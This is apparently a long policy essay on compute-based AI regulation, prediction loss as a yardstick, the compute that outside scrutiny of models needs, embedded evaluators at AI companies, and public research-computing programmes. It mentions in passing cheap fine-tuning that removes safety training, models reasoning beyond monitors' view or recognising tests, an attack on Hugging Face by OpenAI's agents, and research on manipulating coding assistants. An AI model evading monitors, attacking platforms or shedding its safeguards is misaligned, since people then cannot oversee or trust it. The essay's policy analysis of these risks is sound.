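Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) proposes supervising companies instead of models, with a company's total spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. Such a rule would count spending on experiments and would be harder to avoid by making each model smaller. It could also cover a company whose dangerous work is only a small part of what it does, and it would miss a small company with one dangerous model. California and New York already partly do this with their revenue tests, but a company's revenue matters only if it has trained a model above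 the compute threshold.

### Training spread over many sites

Companies no longer need to train a model in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, across several data centres at once. This affects rules based on the number of chips at each site, but not a developer's duties under the three laws, which depend on the total number of operations wherever the chips are.

The US executive order of 2023, for example, required reports on any cluster in a single data centre that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had fast enough networking. Reaching that threshold takes about 101,000 H100 chips running at peak speed. A company with 25,000 H100s at each of five sites would have had nothing to report under that rule, but if the sites worked together at 40% of peak speed, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over three weeks.

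The order also required developers to report very large training runs, which would have covered this case if the company was honest. Dividing the work mostly makes dishonesty harder to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that software for recognising AI training from power use and network traffic becomes less accurate when a customer spreads the work across several cloud providers. A threshold on total training compute is therefore a better legal test than one on cluster size, but enforcing it requires providers to combine their records.

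### Whether compute rules ration access by wealth

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) reject the assumption behind all these rules. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute was used to build it, and that restricting compute is therefore enough to prevent misuse. They focus on American national security policy, especially AI's use as a weapon.

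Their best evidence comes from small military systems. Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on processors roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. A Chinese-made dataset called Zhousidun is used to train software that finds the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither kind of system needs anything close to 10^25 FLOP to train, whereas a very large model that writes marketing copy falls under the rules.

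Gupta and Reddie also argue that compute rules ration access by capital instead of demonstrated danger. Tiered export rules sort buyers by their countries' alliances and place in the supply chain, and many countries face a cap on chips without any evidence that they would misuse them. Within rich countries, a large company can pay for reporting, secure buildings and outside evaluators, while a small laboratory or public-interest group often cannot. Large companies also gain influence over the rules because regulators depend on them for information. Poorer countries end up dependent on services from abroad.

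They would instead define a weapon by its intended use and demonstrated abilities. A government body would continually test combinations of data, algorithms and chips on dangerous tasks, such as designing a new toxic molecule or writing a working cyberattack. If a group of mid-range GPUs could do one of these tasks, officials would change the compute thresholds to match. Those proposing this do not claim that compute is irrelevant, and they acknowledge that central testing could become a bottleneck that favours well-connected organisations.

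Supporters of thresholds, including Sastry and colleagues, mostly accept the point about small systems. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute as a first filter. Regulators would use it to identify models that deserve a closer look, then decide what to do next based on tests of the model itself. Other laws would have to cover a drone targeting system.

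The complaint about wealth applies much more to export controls than to the three supervision laws. SB 53 does not give anyone chips or take them away, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A small laboratory that cannot afford 10^26 FLOP does not have to write reports. But the EU's lower threshold has no revenue test, so a start-up that raised $50 million for one training run could face much the same duties as Google. The argument about influence still applies to all three laws, because they rely on figures that the companies calculate themselves.

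### Prediction quality as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested judging models by how well they predict text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict an enormous body of data, so the quality of its predictions should show how advanced it is, regardless of how much compute it used.

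A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To measure how well it predicts, testers run it on text it has not seen, take the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, average the results and reverse the sign. This figure is the loss, and perplexity is its exponential. Lower values of either mean better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4o typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40% and the unreleased model about 48%.

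Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they have made a specified advance in understanding and monitoring AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for broadly similar limits on 30 November.

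One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it falls when algorithms improve. For this reason, an employee of the evaluation group METR considered it much better than compute alone, in a personal comment included in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Comparing different companies' models by loss per token is awkward because the companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 240. If one divides the passage into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that this would make Anthropic's models look more advanced and closer to any limit, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is easy,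 and dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this problem. The companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it is fixed before reinforcement learning begins. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number:

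| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Similarly, three successive Claude Sonnet models each had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

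Kaplan also objects that developers under a limit could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for instance by changing the last phase of pretraining. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. They might also keep the pretrained model small and rely on more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest.

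That last piece of evidence is weak because it covers only four models from one company, and the largest was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. Kaplan concedes that stronger pretraining also carries a risk, because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, which gives human monitors less to read. The table is more persuasive, and it is enough to rule out a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki did not propose such a limit. He wanted "other measurements" too, but left them largely unspecified.

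Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model, including its ability to evade monitoring, along with measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Both proposals concern how fast the leading companies should advance, and neither company has offered loss as a replacement for the thresholds in law. Loss would fit California's criteria badly, because a developer can only forecast it before training, and outsiders could verify it only by running the unreleased model on text the company had never seen. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to host independent evaluators with access to unreleased models, who could run that test at those two companies. A regulator would still need some other measure, such as compute or revenue, to decide which companies have to let evaluators in.

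## How much computing power outside scrutiny of AI needs

A company can let evaluators in to check its claims about its models. Outsiders can also run a model on computers the company does not control, but only if they have a copy of the model and enough chips. The distribution of chips therefore affects oversight in two opposite ways.

When a few sites hold most of the chips, a regulator has few places to monitor. A regulator that dealt only with the five American hyperscalers would reach the owners of about 71% of the world's AI computing power. But this concentration also means that few organisations can test a developer's claims, and hardly anyone can reproduce the results. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) adds that the organisations with the most compute also set the agenda for what people build and evaluate. Awkward questions may go unstudied if none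 of these organisations wants to ask them.

The conflict is smaller than it looks because many organisations can share one supercomputer and most outside scrutiny needs far fewer chips than training a leading model.

### Fitting a large model into memory

A model runs at normal speed only if all its parameters are in the chips' memory. An open-weight model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them. The four GPUs that a typical academic can use hold 320 gigabytes at most, less than a third of the model.

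Thirteen chips would leave only 40 gigabytes for working memory, which holds intermediate results for every conversation in progress. Since data-centre GPUs usually come in servers of eight, a realistic minimum is two servers, which have 16 chips and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Renting them at the 2023 price used earlier would cost about $90 an hour, or $2,150 a day. A well-funded laboratory can afford that for a week or two, but most academics cannot.

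A mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic, but the whole model still has to be in memory because each new token may use a different part of the network.

Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the same model fits on seven chips, although it may then behave differently from the version customers use. Doctoral students at the University of Utah have been testing the accuracy and trustworthiness of compressed language models on DeltaAI, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, according to NCSA, the centre that runs it. A researcher who finds a fault in a compressed copy still needs the larger machine to show that the full model has it too.

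### From asking questions to retraining

The chips needed vary enormously with the kind of scrutiny. These are rough calculations for the trillion-parameter model, assuming that it uses 37 billion parameters for each token, as DeepSeek's R1 does:

| Kind of scrutiny | H100s the outsider needs | What else the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions through the developer's service | None | An account |
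| Running 10,000 long test tasks | 16 for a day and a half | The parameters |
| Looking for a one-in-a-million behaviour | 16 for 13 months | The parameters |
| Examining internal workings | 16 or more | The parameters |
| Retraining from scratch | 200 for 16 months | Training data and code |

Querying a model takes only a laptop, because the model runs on the developer's chips. The developer can see the questions, limit how many people ask them, and change or withdraw the model before anyone repeats a test.

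Suppose testing at scale uses 100,000 tokens for each of the 10,000 tasks, or a billion tokens in all. At two operations per active parameter, that is 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP. Chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training because they spend most of their time fetching parameters from memory. If they achieve 4% of their peak speed, the tests take about 520 chip-hours and cost $2,900.

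Rare behaviour is far more expensive to find. If a model does something dangerous once in a million tasks, testers need about three million tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is 300 times as many as the 10,000 tasks and would cost nearly $900,000. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would see the same behaviour in ordinary use if its monitoring caught it. An outsider can shorten the search by choosing tasks likely to provoke the behaviour, but has to guess what to look for.

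Examining a model's internal workings means recording or changing the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. Commercial services don't allow this, so researchers need the model's parameters and a machine with enough memory to hold them. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues surveyed 184 papers in this field. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. Much better open-weight models were already available, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering and infrastructure were part of the reason these studies didn't use them. This is plausible, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory at two bytes per parameter. But the survey can't separate the effect of a chip shortage from that of a preference for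 small models, which are quicker to experiment on and easier to understand.

Fine-tuning an existing model can be very cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment that weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model for less than $0.20 by submitting ten harmful examples to the company's own fine-tuning service. An outside group therefore doesn't need to own a cluster to test how well safeguards survive fine-tuning, but people who want to misuse a model can remove or weaken its safeguards just as cheaply.

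Retraining the model from scratch is the only direct way to check some claims, such as the claim that leaving certain texts out of the training data made it safer. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips also store the planned adjustments and running averages of earlier ones. The model would therefore need 16,000 gigabytes, the memory of 200 chips. Training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.3 million chip-hours and cost $13 million. Even a group with that much money could not reproduce the model without its data and code, which developers of open-weight models often keep to themselves. Researchers usually have to repeat the experiment on a much smaller model and hope the result carries over.

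### Shared machines for studying large models

In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers study large open-weight models for free, without hosting their own copies. Northeastern University developed it with NCSA, and NDIF's *The Fabric* describes it as a combination of GPUs and software that scientists can use remotely.

A researcher writes an experiment in a programming tool called NNsight. In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the experiment sets three neurons in a middle layer of a small Llama model to a high value, which makes the model write "lie" where it would have written "truth". NNsight converts the experiment into a list of operations and sends the list to NDIF, where the model is already loaded and, if it is large, spread over many chips. The server inserts the operations into the model's calculation at the right points, then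 sends back only the results the researcher asked to save.

Research groups can save the most chips by sharing one loaded copy of a model. On an ordinary supercomputer, each group gets its own processors and loads its own copy, so twenty groups studying the trillion-parameter model would need 320 chips. If they shared one copy, they could manage with 16, although they would sometimes have to wait.

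DeltaAI, a public machine at NCSA, had 320 GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory each, arranged in groups of four, according to AIwire (2024). NCSA now lists 608. Three groups would hold the trillion-parameter model with about 150 gigabytes to spare, so the whole machine could hold 50 copies. Many users share it, and OpenAI was using nearly 2,900 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. Still, a machine of this size is a serious research tool for examining existing models. In NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI*, Volodymyr Kindratenko, one of DeltaAI's leaders, said that most academic AI researchers had no way to work with models of hundreds of billions of parameters.

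However, a shared machine can only run models whose parameters somebody has released. In the 2024 comparison by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the leading closed models were ahead of the best open ones. Researchers can use NDIF to learn a lot about how large language models work in general, but they can't use it to check a company's claims about a model whose parameters the company keeps secret.

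### Government AI institutes

Some governments have set up institutes that test advanced models. The best equipped is probably the UK's AI Security Institute, which has priority access to the country's public AI supercomputers. One of these, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 chips of the type used in DeltaAI, enough to hold about 450 copies of the trillion-parameter model. The institute shares the machine with universities and companies, so it has far fewer chips for its own work. Even a twentieth of the machine, 272 chips, could complete the search for a one-in-a-million behaviour in about 24 days.

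An institute with this kind of access therefore has enough memory, but it still needs the developers' cooperation. In 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart were able to test versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release because the companies had agreed to provide them. A government could end this reliance on the companies' agreement by passing a law, but not by buying more chips.

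### Evaluators inside AI companies

A review by the non-profit METR helps test whether compute is the main thing outside evaluators lack. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers read the company's report and some unpublished material, and found that a staff survey about the model was too small and too coarse to show much. They also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". They agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. The reviewers found the survey's faults by reading documents carefully, which required no AI chips.

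Anthropic has since given METR much more access, including a private version of the company's August 2026 risk report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Reviewers without this access probably could not have reached that view.

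Readers cannot fully check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) either. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. The public has to trust METR's judgement, but this is better than having only Anthropic's.

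In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in the company's offices on its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto their conclusions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company made this arrangement because it cannot publish safety-relevant information, such as details of compute and training, that would help malicious actors or competitors.

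OpenAI announced its own programme in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that owning chips would help little. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI pays for the computing, approves the staff and decides whether they get any further access they request. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

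Other researchers have criticised the programme for the same reason. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

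Evaluators want to work inside AI companies because testing a finished model tells them only some of what they need to know. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught the problem behind the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on whether a company's monitoring covers all its uses of a model and how staff respond to warnings, which evaluators could not learn from outside however much computing power they had. METR's first task at OpenAI is to examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can run saved copies of the model from different stages of that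 training and read records of what the model did.

So for unreleased models, the main constraint on evaluators is permission, and compute is one of the things they must ask for. OpenAI has promised Apollo Research the tools and compute for independent testing, but an evaluator who wanted 156,000 chip-hours to search for a one-in-a-million behaviour would depend on the company to supply them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or if their findings don't influence decisions. A law that gave evaluators a right of access would need to cover computing time too.

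Nobody needs permission to study released open-weight models or publish the results, and the number of chips a group can use largely determines what it can find out about them.

### Who should control shared computing power

Public machines reduce researchers' dependence on companies but make them depend on whoever allocates computing time. Garrido-Merchán argues that users should have more say. The idea comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that lasted for centuries under rules made by the people who used them. Existing public programmes only partly meet that standard. In the US National AI Research Resource, officials decide who is eligible and how much computing they get. Europe's shared supercomputers are organised in layers, with national centres under a European body, and users have little control there either.

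Giving users control over who gets computing time could matter for oversight. A ministry that promotes a national AI champion has a conflict of interest when a researcher asks for computing time to look for faults in that company's models. A panel elected by researchers would have less reason to refuse.

But computing power is an odd fit for Ostrom's theory. The theory deals with resources from which it is difficult to exclude people, such as fisheries, whereas the owner of chips can easily exclude anyone. Even if users write the rules, the body that pays for the machine can still close it or take it back. Fishermen can also see one another's boats, but a researcher can't see what another user's job is doing. Garrido-Merchán recognises that these features make a shared system harder to sustain, and warns that pooling compute achieves little if the models trained on it then become private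 property. The proposal classifies possible institutions, so it offers little evidence that a user-governed AI supercomputer would work.

Gomes makes a different case for wider access. If the only alternatives are a ban or an expensive foreign service, some people will turn to unofficial tools, smuggled chips or providers that no regulator can audit. A government that offers cheap access to a monitored cloud can see more of this activity. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. That shows how easily people get around workplace bans, but it is little evidence about whether a developer refused chips would do something dangerous. Gomes also accepts that open weights, which give poorer countries some independence, let anyone remove a model's safeguards.

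The opposing argument is that spreading chips more widely weakens control, because regulators have more sites to know about and a developer can divide a large project among several of them.

How much control over frontier training is lost by giving chips to outside researchers depends on the size of each site. If a government gave 100 universities 16 H100s each, the total would be 1,600 chips, about 0.1% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. At 40% of peak speed, one university would need about 50 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Reaching it in six months would require all 100 to take part and link their machines perfectly, and ordinary internet connections would make it much slower. The loss of control would be very small compared with the gain in the number of people able to study a trillion-parameter model.

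If the same 1,600 chips were in one building, the regulator would have one site to watch, the operator could cut off a suspicious job, and a group with a large experiment could borrow several hundred chips for a week instead of being limited to 16. But the operator could also refuse an unwelcome project and leave the researcher with nowhere else to go. Three or four shared facilities under separate operators would avoid that problem and still be easy to supervise.

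## How public programmes give researchers computing time

Several governments already let researchers share large public machines. The main route in the United States is ACCESS, the National Science Foundation (NSF) programme that allocates time and storage on 55 systems. According to ACCESS's *Impact*, 58,952 people received an allocation between September 2022 and June 2026, and the programme served 2,082 institutions. R1 universities accounted for most of the use in the logs that White and colleagues analysed.

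### From application to first job

ACCESS, which provides time on machines such as DeltaAI in Illinois, lets anyone at graduate-student level or above lead a project if they belong to a US university, non-profit, federally funded research centre, military academy or company. Projects can be in any field and have any source of funding, but companies must publish their results. Undergraduates can join projects but not lead them, and schoolteachers can apply for time for a class. Since NSF tightened its security policy in July 2025, retired, self-employed and other unaffiliated researchers can no longer take part.

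ACCESS awards most of its time in credits, and larger requests need more paperwork. The limits below come from ACCESS's *Use credits* and the paperwork from ACCESS's *Prepare Requests*:

| Level | Credit limit | Written application | Reviewers | GPU hours on DeltaAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | A short summary | Staff of the computing centre | 3,000 |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | Staff of the computing centre | 11,250 |
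| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Three pages | Expert panel and centre staff | 22,500 |
| Maximize | None (awarded in machine hours) | Ten pages, plus performance measurements | Expert panel, twice a year | No fixed limit |

The last column depends on the exchange rate for credits. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* says that one credit is equivalent to roughly an hour on one core of an ordinary processor, or a gigabyte of storage, and that a GPU hour requires more credits. Illinois Computes, a service for researchers in Illinois, advises that requests for less than 11,250 hours on DeltaAI fit within Explore or Discover, which implies about 133 credits an hour. The University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program* gives a similar rate, with 1,000 credits converting to 7 GPU hours on DeltaAI, or to 10,000 units on Launch, a machine at Texas A&M.

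An Explore award is enough for this student, because running 10,000 long test tasks would take about 520 chip-hours and ACCESS releases half the award, 1,500 hours, at the start. It releases the other half after a progress report. The full 3,000 hours would run four GPUs for a month and cost about $17,000 to rent at the 2023 price used earlier. According to the Michigan guide, the form takes 10 to 20 minutes. The student also needs a signed letter from an adviser and can't lead anything larger than a Discover project. The search for a one-in-a-million behaviour would take about 156,000 chip-hours, which would require a Maximize award and therefore a more senior applicant.

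Researchers have to exchange their credits for hours on a particular machine, and the centre that runs the machine can approve, change or refuse the exchange. The Zwicky Transient Facility's *ACCESS allocation management*, a guide for astronomers working on a survey of the changing night sky, includes an example. The team had 56 million records of stars' brightness to process at about a quarter of a second each, or roughly 3,900 hours in total. It asked for 5,000 GPU hours because some of the data needed extra memory, and it justified the request in two sentences.

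The process is fairly quick. *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education* (Deems, 2026) reports that ACCESS approved 91% of projects and that a typical project in 2024 took nine days to go from request to first use. The decision took less than a day. More than half of the nine days passed between getting hours on a machine and running the first job, so faster reviews would not save researchers much time.

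Maximize works more like a grant competition. The next round opens on 15 December 2026 and closes on 31 January 2027, and awards start on 1 April. Applicants have to measure how efficiently their software runs at the scale they plan to use. They must also describe the other computers available to them and explain why those aren't enough. Reviewers can reject a proposal that leaves out either part. These requirements favour people without a good campus cluster, but also people who have already had enough computing time to take the measurements.

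### When demand exceeds supply

The panel judges Maximize requests without considering how much computing time is available. If it recommends far more than the machines can supply, ACCESS staff move some projects to less busy machines and apply a formula to the rest. The formula cuts large awards more than small ones and favours projects with NSF funding.

Few applicants had their requests cut deeply in the round that closed in September 2024. ACCESS (2024) reported that 90 projects received a total of more than 4 million GPU hours, that the average project got 90% of what it requested, and that there was room for more. But people who expect a refusal may ask for less or not apply, so the 90% figure doesn't measure unmet need. The total is also small for AI. Even if every hour had been on an H100, it would not quite have been enough to train the 100-billion-parameter example model once.

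Smaller projects are more likely to face a shortage when they try to spend their credits, because a centre can refuse an exchange if its machine is too busy. Centres with spare capacity can charge fewer credits. In November 2024, Jin announced a discount for Anvil, a machine at Purdue. It reduced the charge for an hour on one ordinary processor core to one credit, which does little for AI researchers who need GPUs.

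The Department of Energy runs some of the largest American supercomputers and awards time on them through its own programmes. One of these, INCITE, received 143 proposals for 2026, for a total of more than 141 million node-hours on three machines (INCITE, 2026). A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer. INCITE sets aside 10% of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate. Another programme, ALCC, takes back hours that projects are slow to use. Under the rules in the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that has used less than 10% of its time by 1 November 2026 loses a quarter of what remains. A project that has used 8,000 of 100,000 hours would lose 23,000. This keeps expensive machines from standing idle, but it's hard on a team whose data arrives late.

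### The National AI Research Resource

ACCESS serves all fields of science, while the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is for AI. A law passed in 2020 led to a task force, which published its plan for NAIRR in January 2023. An executive order that October gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024.

The NAIRR pilot mostly pools machines and services that other organisations run. The public ones include NSF-funded supercomputers such as Delta, Bridges-2 and Expanse, and test machines at Argonne National Laboratory, according to Bates in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The pilot also offers most of the systems available through ACCESS, so it has partly been a second way for researchers to get time on the same chips.

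Companies contribute resources that the public centres lack. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide cloud computing, OpenAI and Anthropic provide access to their models, and smaller firms such as Cerebras and Groq provide unusual chips. Nvidia gives selected researchers the use of at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). With eight GPUs per server, the minimum is about 23,000 GPU hours, slightly more than an Accelerate award would buy on DeltaAI. A researcher with sole use of these servers also doesn't have to queue.

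Researchers and teachers at US colleges and non-profits can apply to NAIRR, as can companies with a federal research grant. Applicants submit three pages and wait six to eight weeks, whereas ACCESS approves 83% of its projects in about one working day. NAIRR has since added a start-up option, which provides a small fixed amount of computing time within two weeks.

Some of the supported projects study AI itself. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* gives as examples the National Deep Inference Fabric and a project at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. Others apply AI to problems in other fields, such as identifying crop pests from a collection of 134 million captioned images or planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer. Teachers use NAIRR too. Southern Oregon University, which has few computers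 of its own, has used it to introduce undergraduates to machine learning.

The NAIRR pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. NSF is now making it permanent. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre's duties include building a single national portal, coordinating the organisations that supply computing, and training users (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*).

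GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* says NSF's award of up to $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre covers operations and coordination but not research or new infrastructure, so none of it will buy chips. The award is also smaller than the $45 million price of the 760-GPU system at Texas A&M. FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* pointed out that Congress had not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF invited bids in September 2025. The centre should make computing time easier to find and use, but the amount available will still depend on other budgets and on donors.

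### How many projects NAIRR has supported

Published figures range from 150 to 900:

| Date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 150 awards | Bates |
| September 2025 | More than 400 research teams | CPS-VO |
| Late 2025 | Nearly 600 research projects | Government Technology |
| Spring 2026 | More than 600 research teams, plus 6,000 students | NSF |
| June 2026 | More than 700 research projects | TechNews |
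| September 2026 | More than 800 research projects | NSF |
| September 2026 | About 900 research teams and educators | Bruch |

Most of the difference is due to growth, but the units also vary, since one team can have several projects. This may be why CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reported 400 teams only a few months before Government Technology's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation* reported nearly 600 projects, although the 400 may have been out of date.

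The last two figures come from announcements of the same operations centre. Bruch's figure includes educators, so the extra hundred or so are probably classes. NSF's figure of more than 800 projects in just over two and a half years is the best current one for research alone. By comparison, more than 2,000 projects run jobs through ACCESS in an average month.

### Britain, the European Union and India

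Other governments have made different choices about who pays and who gets priority:

| | United States (ACCESS and NAIRR) | UK AI Research Resource | EU AI Factories | India's GPU scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Federal government, with company donations to NAIRR | National government | The EU and participating countries | Government and users |
| Who qualifies | US researchers and teachers, and some companies | UK researchers, public bodies, start-ups and smaller firms | Researchers, start-ups and smaller firms | Researchers, students, start-ups and public bodies |
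| Charge to users | None | None, but firms must fund part of the project | None for research and innovation | About ₹65 per GPU hour in late 2025 |
| How projects are chosen | Staff check small requests and experts judge large ones | Applicants review one another, with a partial lottery, for large requests | Light checks for small requests and expert review for large ones | Officials approve applications |

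The British programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), began with £250 million and two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists Zenith instead of Dawn, a newer machine also at Cambridge. According to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), the government has committed £1 billion to make the programme at least 20 times larger by 2030.

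Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three routes. Any UK organisation can apply for up to 10,000 GPU hours through Gateway, and small and medium-sized firms can apply for up to 20,000 through Rapid Access. Open Access is for projects that need between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours, far above ACCESS's credit limits. The 2026 round offered 8 million GPU hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year if every chip ran constantly. That is enough for 160 projects at the Open Access minimum or five at the maximum.

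The UK government's *AI open access call* explains how officials chose among proposals. Each applicant had to review up to five other proposals or forfeit their own. To remove the temptation to mark down competitors, the organisers split applicants into pools so that nobody reviewed a direct competitor's proposal. The scores put each proposal into one of three tiers. Proposals in the top tier had priority for computing time, and the organisers could use a partly random draw to share out the rest among the middle tier. A lottery makes sense here because reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one but not separate proposals of similar quality.

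Companies don't pay for the hours, but subsidy rules limit the share of a project's costs that the hours can cover. In a feasibility study or industrial research project, the free computing can make up at most 70% of a small firm's costs and 60% of a medium-sized firm's. For work closer to a finished product, the limits fall to 45% and 35%. A small firm that received computing worth £700,000 for industrial research would need to spend at least £300,000 of its own money on other costs, such as staff and software. This discourages frivolous applications, but it also excludes start-ups that have good ideas but can't fund their share.

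EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, buys supercomputers and hosts them in different member states. AI Compute Access, a website about such programmes, reports that 19 AI Factories had been selected by late 2025. Each offers computing time, training, data services and technical help. Beginners can apply for a small "Playground" allocation, while companies training a model for commercial use can ask for more than 50,000 GPU hours.

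India subsidises computing time instead of giving it away. Private companies own the GPUs, the government pays up to 40% of the cost for eligible users, and the users pay the rest. By late 2025 the scheme had about 38,000 GPUs at an average subsidised price of ₹65 (roughly 75 US cents) an hour. At that price, the 3,000 hours in an Explore award would cost an Indian doctoral student about $2,250. Users who pay are less likely to waste computing time, but charging also excludes good researchers who have no budget for it. In the Brown University survey, 85% of the academics had no budget for cloud computing.

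### How selection rules steer research

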